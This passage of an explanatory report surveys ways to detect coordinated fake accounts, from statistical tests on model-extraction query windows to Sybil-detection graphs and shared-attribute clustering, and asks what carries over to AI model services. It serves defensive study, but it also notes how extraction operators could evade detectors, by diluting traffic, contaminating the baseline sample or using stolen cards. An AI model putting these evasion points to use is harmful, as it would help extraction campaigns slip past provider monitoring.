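To set the threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of innocent batches and took the value that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They then compared each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 innocent batches and averaged the results. The method needs no examples of attacks. Across 14 combinations of attack and normal queries, it did much better than versions of PRADA and SEAT adapted to the same windows:

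| Attack queries in the window | MMD | PRADA, adapted | SEAT, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 7.3% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 18.9% | 31.7% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 25.4% | 64.5% |
| 25% | 100% | 58.2% | 93.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 66.3% | 97.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 77.8% | 100% |

Dividing a campaign among more accounts does not weaken this test, but mixing it with more innocent traffic does, because innocent queries increase the random variation without adding evidence. In the earlier example, if 160,000 extraction queries are 1% of a pool of 16 million, z is 0.1 × 160,000 / √16,000,000 = 4, which just reaches the alarm threshold. In a pool of 160 million, z falls to about 1.3. Larger windows help as long as the campaign's share stays the same. In a smaller experiment with five of the combinations and a 5% share, the MMD test caught 1% of attacks in windows of 100 queries and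 74% in windows of 1,500. But on a large service, even a campaign of millions of requests may be well below 5% of traffic.

The MMD test did worse when Khilar tried it on successive weeks of real chat traffic. It detected 60% of campaigns built from mathematics questions, 32% of those built from programming tasks and 1% of those that covered a broad range of subjects. Khilar had set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, but the test raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks without a campaign, which would be about six a year. The likely explanation is that Liu, Guo and Dong drew their innocent batches from one fixed collection for each combination, whereas real users' interests change from week to week. Khilar's result is probably the better guide to what a provider would see.

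The test also depends on a clean sample of normal traffic. When Liu, Guo and Dong replaced 5% of that sample with attack queries, the false-alarm rate rose to 63%. When they replaced 10%, the rate reached 94%, and the test no longer detected any windows in which 10% of queries came from an attacker, because those windows now matched the sample. An operator could cause this contamination by starting slowly before the provider collected its sample.

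Even a correct alarm shows only that something in the window is unusual. The provider still has to find the accounts responsible, which is the purpose of detectors that compare groups of accounts by content.

### Testing pairs of accounts

Yao and colleagues' detector, FDINet, works on image classifiers and tries to identify colluding accounts by comparing them two at a time. For each class, the provider chooses up to 100 training images that the model recognises with high confidence. At each of five layers of the network, FDINet measures the distance between the model's internal representation of a query and its representation of each chosen image, so 100 images give a list of 500 distances. Queries from the same extraction method tend to produce similar lists.

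FDINet first uses these lists to classify each account separately and discards those that seem innocent. It then runs a t-test on each remaining pair. The test's p-value is the probability of seeing a difference between two averages at least as large as the one observed if the true averages were equal. FDINet treats a pair as colluding when the p-value is above 0.05, meaning the test found no clear difference between them. In a simulation with 100 clients, of which 2 to 20 took part in each attack, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly.

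A high p-value is weak evidence of collusion because it can mean either that two accounts are alike or that there is too little data to tell them apart. Two accounts with only a handful of queries each would often be labelled as colluding just because of the lack of data. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every client 50,000 queries, as many as they used for an entire attack through one account in their other experiments. They therefore tested several accounts that each ran a full-sized attack, not one attack split into small parts.

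Similarity also doesn't show that accounts have the same operator. FDINet had trouble separating two different attacks that drew on the same collection of images, so it might also link unrelated customers who use the same app. A service with a million accounts also has about 500 billion pairs to compare, which is far too many unless the first stage removes nearly all the accounts, and that stage checks them one at a time.

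## How do friendship and trust graphs separate real accounts from fake ones?

A social network's users have already linked themselves to people they know, so the network does not need to compare every pair of accounts. These links form a graph in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge. An operator can create any number of fake accounts and link them to one another freely, but a link to a real person needs that person's consent. If few people consent, the fake accounts form a cluster with only a few edges to real accounts. Methods that look for such sparsely connected clusters worked well on a Spanish social network, but on a Chinese one, fake accounts had befriended millions of real users, so there was no such cluster to find.

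### The narrow cut

Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006), in *SybilGuard*, proposed using trust graphs to limit fake accounts in the peer-to-peer systems that Douceur had studied. They called a tie between a real account and a fake one an attack edge. The number of attack edges depends on how many real people the attacker fools, not on how many fake accounts the attacker creates. An attacker with 50 attack edges can connect 100 fakes through them or 100,000, but with 100,000, removing just 50 edges would cut off a huge number of accounts. *SybilGuard* assumes that large groups of real people are rarely connected to the rest of the graph by so few ties. It also assumes that a tie means real trust, as between colleagues or relatives, and not a casual online friendship.

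Searching for the narrowest cut directly is impractical on a large graph, so most methods use random walks. A random walk starts at one account and moves at each step to a randomly chosen friend of the current account. After enough steps, the chance that the walk is at a given account no longer depends on where it started and is proportional to that account's number of friends. The number of steps this takes is the graph's mixing time. In a "fast-mixing" graph, the mixing time grows only logarithmically with the number of accounts.

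A random walk that starts at a real account must cross an attack edge, a link between a real account and a fake one, to reach the fake region. With *n* real accounts and *g* attack edges, the probability that a walk of *l* steps from a random real account crosses one is at most *gl*/*n*. For a million real accounts, 1,000 attack edges and 20 steps, this probability is at most 2%.

SybilGuard lets one account, the verifier, decide whether to trust another by comparing their random routes through the friendship graph. Each account fixes in advance which friend a route goes to next, depending on which friend it came from, so two routes that enter an account along the same edge stay together from then on. The verifier accepts another account if their routes cross. Routes from the fake region merge when they pass through the same attack edge (a friendship between a fake account and a real one).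 Only one account can register for each position along the merged route, so the number of fakes admitted per attack edge cannot exceed the route's length. In a simulated network of a million accounts, the routes had about 2,000 steps and each attack edge admitted about 2,000 fakes. The method gave no guarantee above roughly 15,000 attack edges.

Two years later, *SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, replaced the long route with many short ones and compared only the last edge of each. This cut the number of accepted fakes to about 10 per attack edge, and the guarantee held for up to about 100,000 attack edges. To outnumber a million real users, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 ties to real people, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also tested the fast-mixing assumption on three real networks of up to nearly a million users and found that 10 to 20 steps were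 enough. Mixing was slower in later measurements of other networks.

*SybilInfer* (Danezis and Mittal, 2009) estimates the probability that each account is real instead of giving a yes or no. The method runs short random walks from every account and records where each begins and ends. For many candidate sets of real accounts, it then calculates how likely those records would be if walks spread easily within the set and rarely left it. An account's probability of being real is the share of the likely sets that contain it. The method does not guarantee a limit on the number of fakes per attack edge (a link between a real account and a fake one).

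SybilInfer needs at least one account known to be real. Otherwise, an attacker could build a fake network with the same structure as the real one, and no calculation on the graph alone could identify the fake one.

### SybilRank

The early methods were slow on large networks and were designed for users who had to judge one another without a central authority. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, designed SybilRank for a company that can see the whole graph. It sorts accounts by how likely they are to be fake, so that staff can inspect the worst ones first:

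1. Staff check some accounts by hand and choose real ones as seed accounts. SybilRank divides a fixed amount of trust equally among them.
2. In each round, every account passes on all its trust in equal shares to its friends, and keeps what its friends pass to it.
3. SybilRank stops after about log *n* rounds, where *n* is now the total number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Those at the bottom are the suspects.

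If T*ᵢ*(*v*) is the trust of account *v* after round *i*, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends of account *u*, the second step is

T*ᵢ*(*v*) = sum of T*ᵢ*₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*) over all friends *u* of *v*

If the total trust is 1, an account's trust after *i* rounds is the probability that a random walk from a seed is at that account after *i* moves. The third step, stopping the rounds early, matters most because most of the trust is still among real accounts at that point. If the rounds continued, trust would spread through the fake region too, until every account's trust was proportional to its number of friends. The fourth step, which divides trust by number of friends, would then give every account the same score.

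In an example with eight accounts, A, B, C and D are real and are all friends with one another. E, F, G and H are fake and are also all friends with one another. The only attack edge joins D to E. One unit of trust starts on A, and there are log₂ 8 = 3 rounds.

| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 divided by friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.185 | 0.062 |
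| B | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.252 | 0.063 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| F, G and H, each | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.007 |

In round 2, D splits its 0.333 four ways, so 0.083 crosses to E. In round 3, E sends a quarter of that back to D and a quarter to each of the other fakes. The lowest real account, A, ends with more than four times the score of the highest fake, E. After many more rounds, all eight scores would have settled at 1/26, or about 0.038, where 26 is the sum of the accounts' friend counts. The two groups have the same shape, so only the choice of seed makes the second one look fake. If staff had picked H as the seed by mistake, the ranking would have been reversed.

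Extra attack edges close the gap. Suppose C also befriends F, then B befriends G, and finally A befriends H:

| Attack edges | Share of trust on fakes | Scores of real accounts | Scores of fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.062 to 0.074 | 0.007 to 0.014 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.051 to 0.063 | 0.014 to 0.017 |
| 3 | 31% | 0.042 to 0.047 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 44% | 0.023 to 0.039 | 0.023 to 0.039 |

With four attack edges, each real account has one fake friend. The seed's fake friend, H, now ties for the highest score, while the seed ties for the lowest.

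Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank by attaching 5,000 simulated fakes to a sample of 10,000 real Facebook users. With 1,500 attack edges (links between fake and real accounts), its AUC was about 0.70. They also proved that if the attack edges fall at random and the real region mixes fast, the number of fakes that outrank real accounts grows at most in proportion to *g* log *n*, where *g* is the number of attack edges and *n* is the number of accounts. This guarantee is similar to SybilLimit's, but SybilRank needs much less computation.

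*Interpreting Graph-based Sybil Detection Methods as Low-Pass Filtering* (2022) describes SybilRank as a low-pass filter, which in signal processing removes fast variation and keeps slow variation. SybilRank's rounds first smooth out differences in trust between close friends, while the difference between the real and fake regions fades slowly because little trust crosses between them.

### Belief propagation

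SybilRank uses only accounts known to be real, although a provider that bans accounts also has a list of bad ones. An earlier method called CIA starts its walks from known fakes and returns to them at random intervals. *SybilBelief* (Gong, Frank and Mittal, 2013) uses both known real and known fake accounts.

SybilBelief gives each edge a weight *w*, which says how strongly two friends tend to be of the same kind. The researchers used *w* = 0.9. If the status of an account's friends is known, and nothing else is known about the account, then

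odds that the account is real = (0.9 / 0.1)^(real friends − fake friends)

Each real friend multiplies an account's odds of being real by 9, and each fake friend divides them by 9. An account with three real friends and one fake friend has odds of 9² = 81 to 1, or a 99% chance. With one friend of each kind, the chance is 50%.

The status of most friends is unknown too, so SybilBelief uses belief propagation, which passes messages along every edge in both directions. The message from account *u* to account *v* estimates whether *v* is real, using the messages that *u* received in the previous round from all its other friends. It excludes the message from *v* so that *v*'s own estimate isn't sent directly back to it. This method gives exact probabilities on a graph without loops, but friendship graphs have many loops, so the results are approximate and the messages may never converge. SybilSCAR,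 which Wang, Zhang and Gong published in 2017, replaces the messages with a simpler rule that sets an account's score to its starting score plus a weighted sum of its friends' scores. These scores converge if the weights are small enough.

In tests on three real networks, SybilBelief ranked accounts better than SybilRank and CIA, and its advantage grew with the number of attack edges. When 10 of the 100 known real accounts and 10 of the 100 known fakes had the wrong label, the accuracy of SybilRank and CIA fell sharply, while SybilBelief's hardly changed. This is useful to a provider, since some of the accounts it has banned will be innocent.

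Gong and colleagues made the fake region by copying the real network, then added attack edges between the two at random. They acknowledged that they had not tested actual fake accounts, because they could not obtain a trust network in which the fakes were known. The tests therefore built in the assumption that fakes form a separate region.

### When real communities look fake

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and the vote-counting method SumUp. The researchers built a network of 512 real accounts in two equal communities with few ties between them, chose one trusted account, and used each method to rank the rest. All four methods ranked the trusted account's own community first, but the rankings had little else in common. The methods were detecting communities, and an ordinary community-detection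 algorithm found fakes about as well.

Real people also form communities, so to someone in one town, a group of strangers in another can look much like a cluster of fakes. Viswanath and colleagues rewired a network step by step so that its two halves became less connected to each other, while keeping the number of accounts and ties the same. As the halves separated, the AUC of every detection method fell close to 0.5, the value for random guessing. Across eight real networks, detection was also less accurate where communities were stronger, with a correlation of −0.81.

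Attackers can exploit this by carefully choosing which accounts to link to. In a Facebook network of graduate students, the researchers let fake accounts link to accounts close to the trusted one. The number of attack edges stayed the same, but the AUC fell well below 0.5, meaning the methods tended to rank fakes above real students.

SybilRank partly solves the first problem by placing seeds in every large community. In a simulation with five communities and 50 seeds, spreading the seeds across communities worked better than putting them all in one. SybilRank is less effective against careful attackers. When simulated attackers linked to accounts near a seed, it lost accuracy, though it held up better than competing methods.

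### Tuenti

Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, employed 14 people full-time to deal with fake accounts. They relied on user reports, and only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake. In August 2011, Cao and colleagues ran SybilRank on the network's 11 million accounts and 1.4 billion friendships. They first used a standard algorithm to find communities, 25 of which had more than 100,000 members. Staff checked about 100 accounts by hand to choose the seeds.

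The researchers then inspected 2,000 accounts at the bottom of the ranking, and all were fake. Further up, they randomly sampled 100 accounts from each block of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Above those, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%.

The researchers estimate that staff could check the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts in 570 hours and find about 180,000 fakes. Finding as many from user reports would take about 10,300 hours. The estimate that 90% of these accounts are fake comes from a sample of about 400, so it is accurate to within roughly three percentage points. This is strong evidence of high precision on a live service. Recall is unknown because Tuenti did not allow the researchers to publish the total number of fakes on the network.

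Tuenti also suited the method unusually well. People could join only by invitation, so every fake had at least one tie from the start, and the fakes were densely connected to one another. To check that few ties linked fakes to real users, the researchers compared random walks from 1,000 random users and 100 confirmed fakes in each large community. Walks from the random users usually settled within 100 steps, while those from fakes took much longer. The researchers had first simplified the graph by setting aside very recent accounts and removing the ties of extremely popular ones, some of which were well-maintained fakes.

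A later system, Íntegro, was designed to reduce the damage from attack edges. It predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their ties less weight, so that less trust passes through them to the fakes. According to Boshmaf (2016), Íntegro's precision at Tuenti was up to ten times that of SybilRank. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, SybilRank's must have been 10% or less where the difference was greatest. The 90% precision SybilRank achieved in 2011 evidently does not hold for every part of the ranking or every state of the network.

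### Renren

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) studied 667,723 fake accounts banned by Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Most of these accounts (over 70% in one part of the paper, 80% in another) were not friends with any other fake account. The rest formed 7,094 separate groups, nearly all with fewer than ten members.

The largest group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 ties among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges (ties to real accounts), or 73 attack edges for every internal tie. At its rate of 10 fakes per attack edge, SybilLimit could accept up to 98 million fakes. SybilBelief would rate the average account in the group as almost certainly real, because it had about 155 real friends and 4 fake ones. Every group of fakes the researchers found had more attack edges than internal ties.

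Even the ties between fakes seem to have been accidental. When the researchers put the friendships of 1,000 fakes in chronological order, the ties to other fakes were scattered almost at random. Operators who wanted to link their accounts would probably have done so first, before approaching strangers. The operators' software looked for popular users to befriend. Successful fakes were popular, and fakes accepted nearly every request, so the software sometimes connected one fake to another without the operator knowing.

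Real users accepted only 26% of friend requests from fakes, compared with 79% of requests from ordinary users. Fakes made up for this by sending far more requests, often using photographs of attractive young people. A low acceptance rate therefore protects a graph only if something also limits the number of requests.

Yang and colleagues built a detector based on this behaviour. It measures how often an account sends friend requests, what share are accepted, and how many of its friends know one another. In a test on 1,000 fake and 1,000 real accounts, fixed thresholds on these measures caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real accounts. Renren used an adaptive version to find and ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. A 0.5% error rate would still be too high for automatic bans, because among 120 million users it would affect 600,000 innocent people.

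The Tuenti and Renren results are compatible. A cut separates fake accounts from real ones when ties are hard for an attacker to obtain, and a network's operator has to measure how hard they are to obtain before relying on one of these methods.

### Learning from how people respond

Facebook's researchers developed Renren's signal further in *Friend or Faux* (2020), which introduced SybilEdge. This method looks at whom a new user asks to be friends and how those people respond. Some people are much better than others at recognising fakes, so their refusals are more informative. SybilEdge reached an AUC above 0.9 on new Facebook users who had sent only a few requests. According to *Friend or Faux*, many earlier evaluations had left out anyone who had joined in the previous one to six months, even though fake accounts can do a lot of harm in that time.

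*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (2025) uses people's responses to friend requests to prepare the graph for other detectors. If a user is known to refuse fakes reliably, anyone whose request that user accepts is probably real. This helps identify more real accounts and likely attack edges before a method like SybilRank runs. According to the paper, existing algorithms usually assume there are very few attack edges, so researchers were still working on the problem found on Renren fourteen years later.

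Graph neural networks can combine signals about each account with the shape of the graph. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as its age, the share of its requests that people accepted and how many of its friends know one another. In each layer, the network averages the lists belonging to an account's friends, combines the average with the account's own list, and applies weights learned from labelled examples. After two layers, an account's list also reflects its friends' friends. A last step converts the list into a probability that the account is fake.

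SybilRank and SybilBelief fix in advance how much a tie to a real account counts, whereas a graph neural network can learn this from the data. On Renren, for example, it might learn that an account with 150 friends who do not know one another is more likely to be fake. SybilHP, listed in the survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), keeps the older approach but predicts how likely friends are to be both real or both fake instead of assuming it. But methods that learn from labels depend on the fakes a provider has already caught, so they may miss accounts whose operators behave differently.

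### Model services have no friendships

Most machine learning services cannot use any of these methods directly, because their customers have no reason to befriend one another. Without edges between accounts, SybilRank cannot spread trust beyond the seeds, so every other account would score zero.

A few services do have ties between accounts, such as referrals or invitations to a shared workspace, but these are easy to fake. An operator could open a workspace and invite 500 accounts of its own. That group would have no attack edges, but neither would a genuine company that bought access for 500 employees, since its staff have no reason to share a workspace with anyone outside. Isolation would be strong evidence of fake accounts on a social network, but here it does not separate the two groups. The signal that worked at Renren is also missing, because customers of a model service do not send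 requests that strangers can refuse.

A provider could use a social network's graph by asking customers to sign in through that network, as Danezis and Mittal suggested for peer-to-peer systems. Its customers could then include any fake accounts the network had failed to catch. New accounts would still be hard to judge. Tuenti's analysis excluded very recent users, and relay operators replace banned accounts within hours. The method would not detect the use of a stolen API key, because the account behind it belongs to a real customer with real connections.

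A model service can observe which accounts share something, such as a payment card or a device. In a graph built from those links, an edge suggests a shared owner rather than trust between two people, so the detector has to look for accounts that are too closely linked.

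## What graph can a service draw when its users have no ties to each other?

A service can draw a shared-attribute graph, which links accounts that use the same payment card, device, email address or network address. An operator with thousands of accounts is likely to reuse some of these because separate ones for every account are expensive. Social networks and payment companies have caught large numbers of fake accounts with such graphs, but no AI company has published a test of one on its own customers.

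### From shared cards to linked accounts

A service can start with a graph that has accounts on one side and the attributes they use on the other. An edge joins each account to every attribute it has used. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) defines an attribute's fan-out as the number of accounts that have used it. The service can then build a graph of accounts alone by joining every two accounts that share at least one attribute.

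Some attributes need processing before they can link accounts. No two accounts have the same email address, but a script that makes up thousands of addresses often follows a pattern. To find such patterns in nicknames, *Study of Wechat Sybil Detection* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) replaces each lowercase letter with L and each digit with D. Applied to email addresses, the same rule turns both kelly4821 and jason9377 into LLLLLDDDD. A provider could similarly treat a prompt template as an attribute of every account that sends a variation of it. It could also link accounts that act at the same moments, although timing needs its own tests.

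The conversion makes popular attributes dominate the graph. A card that 4 accounts use produces 6 pairs of accounts, while an address that 5,000 accounts use produces about 12.5 million.

### How strangers end up in one group

The simplest way to find groups is to take connected components. The provider starts with one account, adds every account linked to it, then every account linked to those, and continues until none are left. This works if each attribute belongs to one owner, but different owners often share a network address.

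Suppose every account uses two IP addresses, one at home and one on a phone, and shares each with two strangers. Any one account then links directly to 4 others. Their other addresses lead to 8 more accounts, the next step adds 16, and after 18 steps the total passes a million. Almost everyone ends up in one group, including the accounts in any campaign. Ignoring popular addresses wouldn't help, because no address in this example has more than three users.

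*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system at a payment platform that separates strong evidence of a link between accounts from weak evidence. Accounts have a "hard link" if they share a phone number, email address, card, bank account or national ID. They have a "soft link" if they share a device fingerprint (a combination of technical details about a device), a browser cookie or a network address. The system first merges each connected component of the hard-link graph into a single node, which reduced the graph from 25 million nodes to 7.7 million. It then joins these nodes by their soft links and looks for dense clusters. This doubled coverage compared with using hard links alone, while precision stayed high.

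Merging can still turn two strangers into one node, for example if a telephone company reissues a number. Large nodes also accumulate soft links, because the weight between two nodes is a sum over all pairs of their accounts. Two firms with 50 accounts each in the same office building would have 2,500 soft links between them from one shared address.

### Weighting by rarity

Another remedy is to give a shared attribute more weight when fewer accounts use it. If *N* is the total number of accounts and *n* is the number that use the attribute,

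weight = ln(*N* / *n*)

A service can weight shared attributes by inverse document frequency, the formula search engines use to make rare words count for more than common ones. On a service with a million accounts, a card that 4 accounts share gets a weight of ln(1,000,000 / 4), or about 12.4. An address that 5,000 accounts share gets about 5.3, and an attribute that every account has gets 0.

The fraction *n*/*N* is the probability that a randomly chosen account has the attribute, so the weight measures how surprising a coincidence would be. Adding the weights of several attributes is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, which is correct if the attributes are independent.

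In the following example, the provider links two accounts if their shared attributes have a total weight of at least 10, which corresponds to a chance of about 1 in 22,000.

| Pair | Shared attributes (accounts that use each) | Total weight | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card (4) | 12.4 | Yes |
| B and C | Mobile network's address (5,000) | 5.3 | No |
| C and D | Campus address (5,000), university email domain (20,000) | 5.3 + 3.9 = 9.2 | No |
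| D and E | Browser version (100,000) | 2.3 | No |

Without weights, all five accounts would form one component. Weighting the links makes the single strong link between A and B count for more than the two weak links between C and D, and only A and B end up in the same component.

But C and D come close to being linked. If C also had D's browser version, their total would rise to 11.5 and the provider would link two students who may never have met. This mistake comes from treating the attributes as independent. Most people on a campus network have a university email address, so once two accounts share the network, sharing the email domain adds little evidence. When several attributes usually occur together, a provider can reduce this error by counting only the rarest one.

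Rarity also can't show whether the sharing is innocent. A and B might be a married couple. Their link is a good reason to pool their queries and judge the accounts together, but not to ban them.

### Searching for dense groups

A campaign may leave no single strong link if its accounts share many fairly common attributes. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, therefore search for whole groups that share too much. They designed their algorithm, Fraudar, to find fake followers and reviews, with users on one side of the graph and the accounts or products they promote on the other. It runs on any two-sided graph. Each group gets a density score:

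score = (total weight of edges inside the group) / (accounts + attributes in the group)

An edge to an attribute that *d* accounts use has a weight of 1 / ln(*d* + 5). The discount keeps popular attributes from dominating, and the 5 prevents extreme weights when *d* is small. Three invented groups show the effect:

| Group | Edges | Weight per edge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 accounts that share one card | 4 | 0.455 | 0.36 |
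| 5,000 customers who share one campus address | 5,000 | 0.117 | 0.12 |
| 400 accounts that each use 50 of the same 100 proxy addresses | 20,000 | 0.188 | 7.5 |

The third group stands out even though each of its addresses serves 200 accounts. Independent customers might share one or two addresses, but they would be unlikely to share 50 from the same pool.

Checking every possible group is out of the question, since even 50 accounts can form more than a quadrillion. Fraudar takes a greedy approach:

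1. It starts with all accounts and attributes and calculates their score.
2. It removes the account or attribute whose remaining edges have the lowest total weight.
3. It repeats this until nothing is left, recording the score each time.
4. It returns the group that had the highest score along the way.

Fraudar's result always has at least half the score of the best possible group. In the best group, each member's edges must weigh at least as much as the group's score, because otherwise removing that member would raise the score. When Fraudar first removes a member of this group, all the others are still present, so that member's edges weigh at least that much. Fraudar always removes the node whose edges weigh least, so the edges of every other remaining node weigh at least as much. Adding up these weights counts each edge twice, so the guarantee is half the best score.

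Fraudar also resists camouflage, in which operators add innocent-looking edges to hide suspicious ones. If the 400 accounts also connected through a campus network, they would add edges outside the group, but the weights inside it would stay the same because the discount depends on how many accounts use an attribute. If it depended on how many attributes an account uses, operators could lower the weight of their suspicious edges by adding harmless ones.

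Hooi and colleagues ran Fraudar on a 2009 Twitter graph with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, and 68% of all possible follows between the two sides existed. Reviewers checked random samples without knowing which accounts Fraudar had flagged. They classified 57% of the sampled followers as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of unflagged users with similar follower counts. The group was clearly unusual, but 57% is far too low to justify automatic bans.

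A more basic difficulty with applying Fraudar to a model service is that someone copying a model gains nothing from an edge to a card or an address. People who sell fake followers have to create edges because that is what they sell, and Fraudar's guarantee limits how many they can sell undetected. An operator copying a model shares cards and addresses among accounts only to save money. Buying more of them would make the group less dense, which might defeat Fraudar even though camouflage doesn't.

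### WeChat: catching fakes on the day they register

WeChat, China's largest social network, uses shared attributes to find fake accounts before they have made friends or sent messages. *Detecting Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks at the Time of Registrations* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2019) introduced its detector, Ianus. Ianus checks each pair of new accounts for synchronization (shared features) and anomalies (oddities in how they registered). It uses these features to build a graph in which fakes have many links to one another and real users have few or none, then flags accounts based on the graph's structure. WeChat ran Ianus daily, and it caught about 400,000 fakes per million new accounts. WeChat's security team checked its results manually and found that its precision was above 96%.

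Ianus needs labelled examples of fake and real accounts. Yang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on Ianus, built a related WeChat detector that does without them, and published its weights:

| What two new accounts have in common | Weight |
|---|---|
| Device | 2.0 |
| Wi-Fi router | 1.5 |
| First three of the four numbers in the network address | 1.0 |
| Phone number except for the last four digits | 1.0 |
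| Nickname pattern | 1.0 |
| Full network address | 0.5 |
| App version | 0.5 |
| Operating system | 0.5 |

Each anomaly that both accounts have, such as an outdated operating system or registration between 2 and 5 a.m., adds 0.5 or 1.0 to the pair's score. The detector links the accounts if the score exceeds 3.5. Sharing a device and router gives exactly 3.5, so the accounts need one more thing in common, such as the operating system. About 1.5 million registrations a day create over a trillion possible pairs, but the detector compares only accounts that share at least one value. It processes a million accounts in about 20 minutes.

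After forming connected components, the detector applies a step meant to spare innocent accounts that have ended up in a group of fakes. It adds up the weights of each account's links, applies tanh, which rises from 0 towards 1, and flags the account if the result is above 0.75. As described, this step spares no accounts, because every link weighs more than 3.5 and tanh(3.5) is already 0.998, so a single link is enough to flag an account. The detector's precision must therefore come from the choice of features and the high threshold for links.

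Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 10.4 million accounts that registered in one week of October 2017, about 5 million of which were fake. Precision was about 96% and recall 50% to 60%. Rules based on one attribute, such as flagging every account at an address with more than 500 registrations, had much lower precision. A month later, with the same settings, precision was about 92% and recall about 70%. In later daily use, appeals and spot checks suggested precision of 90% to 95%.

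These figures depend heavily on how common fakes were. With 60% recall and 96% precision, the detector would have flagged 3 million fakes and 125,000 of the 5.4 million innocent accounts, a false-alarm rate of about 2.3%. If only 7% of new accounts were fake, the share a Stripe speaker gave for multi-account abuse at AI companies, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 66%, meaning about one in three flagged accounts would be innocent.

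### Facebook: describing an account by its surroundings

Xu, Goossen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Entity Classification*, describe a Facebook system that judges accounts one at a time but bases its judgment on what surrounds them. Its graph includes friends, groups and posts as well as devices and network addresses. The system works in four steps:

1. It follows an account's edges to its neighbours and usually on to their neighbours, using a sample of up to 50 for each measurement.
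2. It summarises the neighbours' properties with averages, percentiles and similar statistics. One measurement might be how many accounts registered from the same address, and another the average age of a user's friends' accounts. There are over 20,000 of these "deep features".
3. A neural network reduces them to 32 numbers. It learns to do this from over 30 million accounts that simpler rules or user reports had marked as abusive, along with a large sample of presumably innocent ones.
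4. A set of decision trees turns the 32 numbers into a score. The trees learn from 240,000 accounts that Facebook's staff had checked.

The system ignores the account's own properties because an operator can easily change them. An operator has much less control over the other accounts on the same network address or the friends of the account's friends. When the researchers gave an experimental spam detector data on whether each user posted links, it flagged almost everyone who did.

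In a test on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, the system caught half of the abusive ones at a precision of 95%. A model that used only each account's own behaviour never reached that precision. In live use, the system's precision stayed at or above 97% for a month. About 3.8% of active accounts were abusive during that time, and Xu and colleagues estimate the share would have been 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. The estimate assumes no other system would have caught the same accounts soon afterwards, and it covers hacked accounts and spammers as well as fake accounts.

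Facebook removed hundreds of millions of accounts this way. Even at 98% precision, millions of those would be innocent, and their owners could complete a challenge or ask for human review. The researchers removed age, gender and country from the features so that the system would not, for example, penalise young people just because many fakes claim to be young. They found no group of users for whom it performed significantly worse, but warned that retraining could change this.

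### What carries over to AI accounts

The WeChat, Facebook and Twitter results come from social networks, and Liu's come from a payment platform. Nobody has shown that these methods work as well on a machine learning service. Facebook's result is the hardest to transfer, because Xu and colleagues did not report how much it depended on friendships rather than on devices and addresses.

Anthropic comes closest to describing such a graph for AI accounts. It reports that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and mentions tools for identifying coordinated activity across many accounts, but it has not explained how those tools work. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) notes that providers' methods for detecting coordination are not public, and its own experiments use no payment, network or device data. Providers can't easily fill this gap by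 releasing artificial records for researchers. According to *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, generators that produce each record independently cannot reproduce the sharing between accounts that a fraud graph needs.

A model service also has fewer attributes to work with. Device identity matters most at WeChat, where people register through a phone app, but a program that sends API requests from a rented server has no phone to identify. Alibaba used virtual cards and disposable email addresses, which are easy to change. Moonshot spread its accounts over several access routes, which Anthropic says made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. If an operator buys some of its access through a cloud company, the provider may never see the card that would link those accounts to the rest.

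Innocent customers can be harder to separate from fakes too, since a large company's staff may form a denser group than any campaign. A campaign on a model service can also create links to an innocent customer without the customer's knowledge, by paying with their stolen card or sending traffic through their home connection. On Facebook, by contrast, operators who want to make an innocent person look fake must persuade that person to accept several friend requests.

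Sharing data between companies can also be too slow, as banks have found. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a shared store where banks record device fingerprints and how many transactions from each device proved fraudulent. The fingerprints are hashed, so banks can warn each other without exchanging customer data. Sharing helped more as more banks joined, but most of a fraud ring's activity took place before any bank had confirmed the fraud. AI companies could build a similar store, and Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. But relays replace banned accounts within hours, so records of confirmed abuse would often arrive too late. If the new accounts use new cards and email addresses, their network addresses may be the only attribute they share with the old ones.

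## How much does a shared IP address prove?

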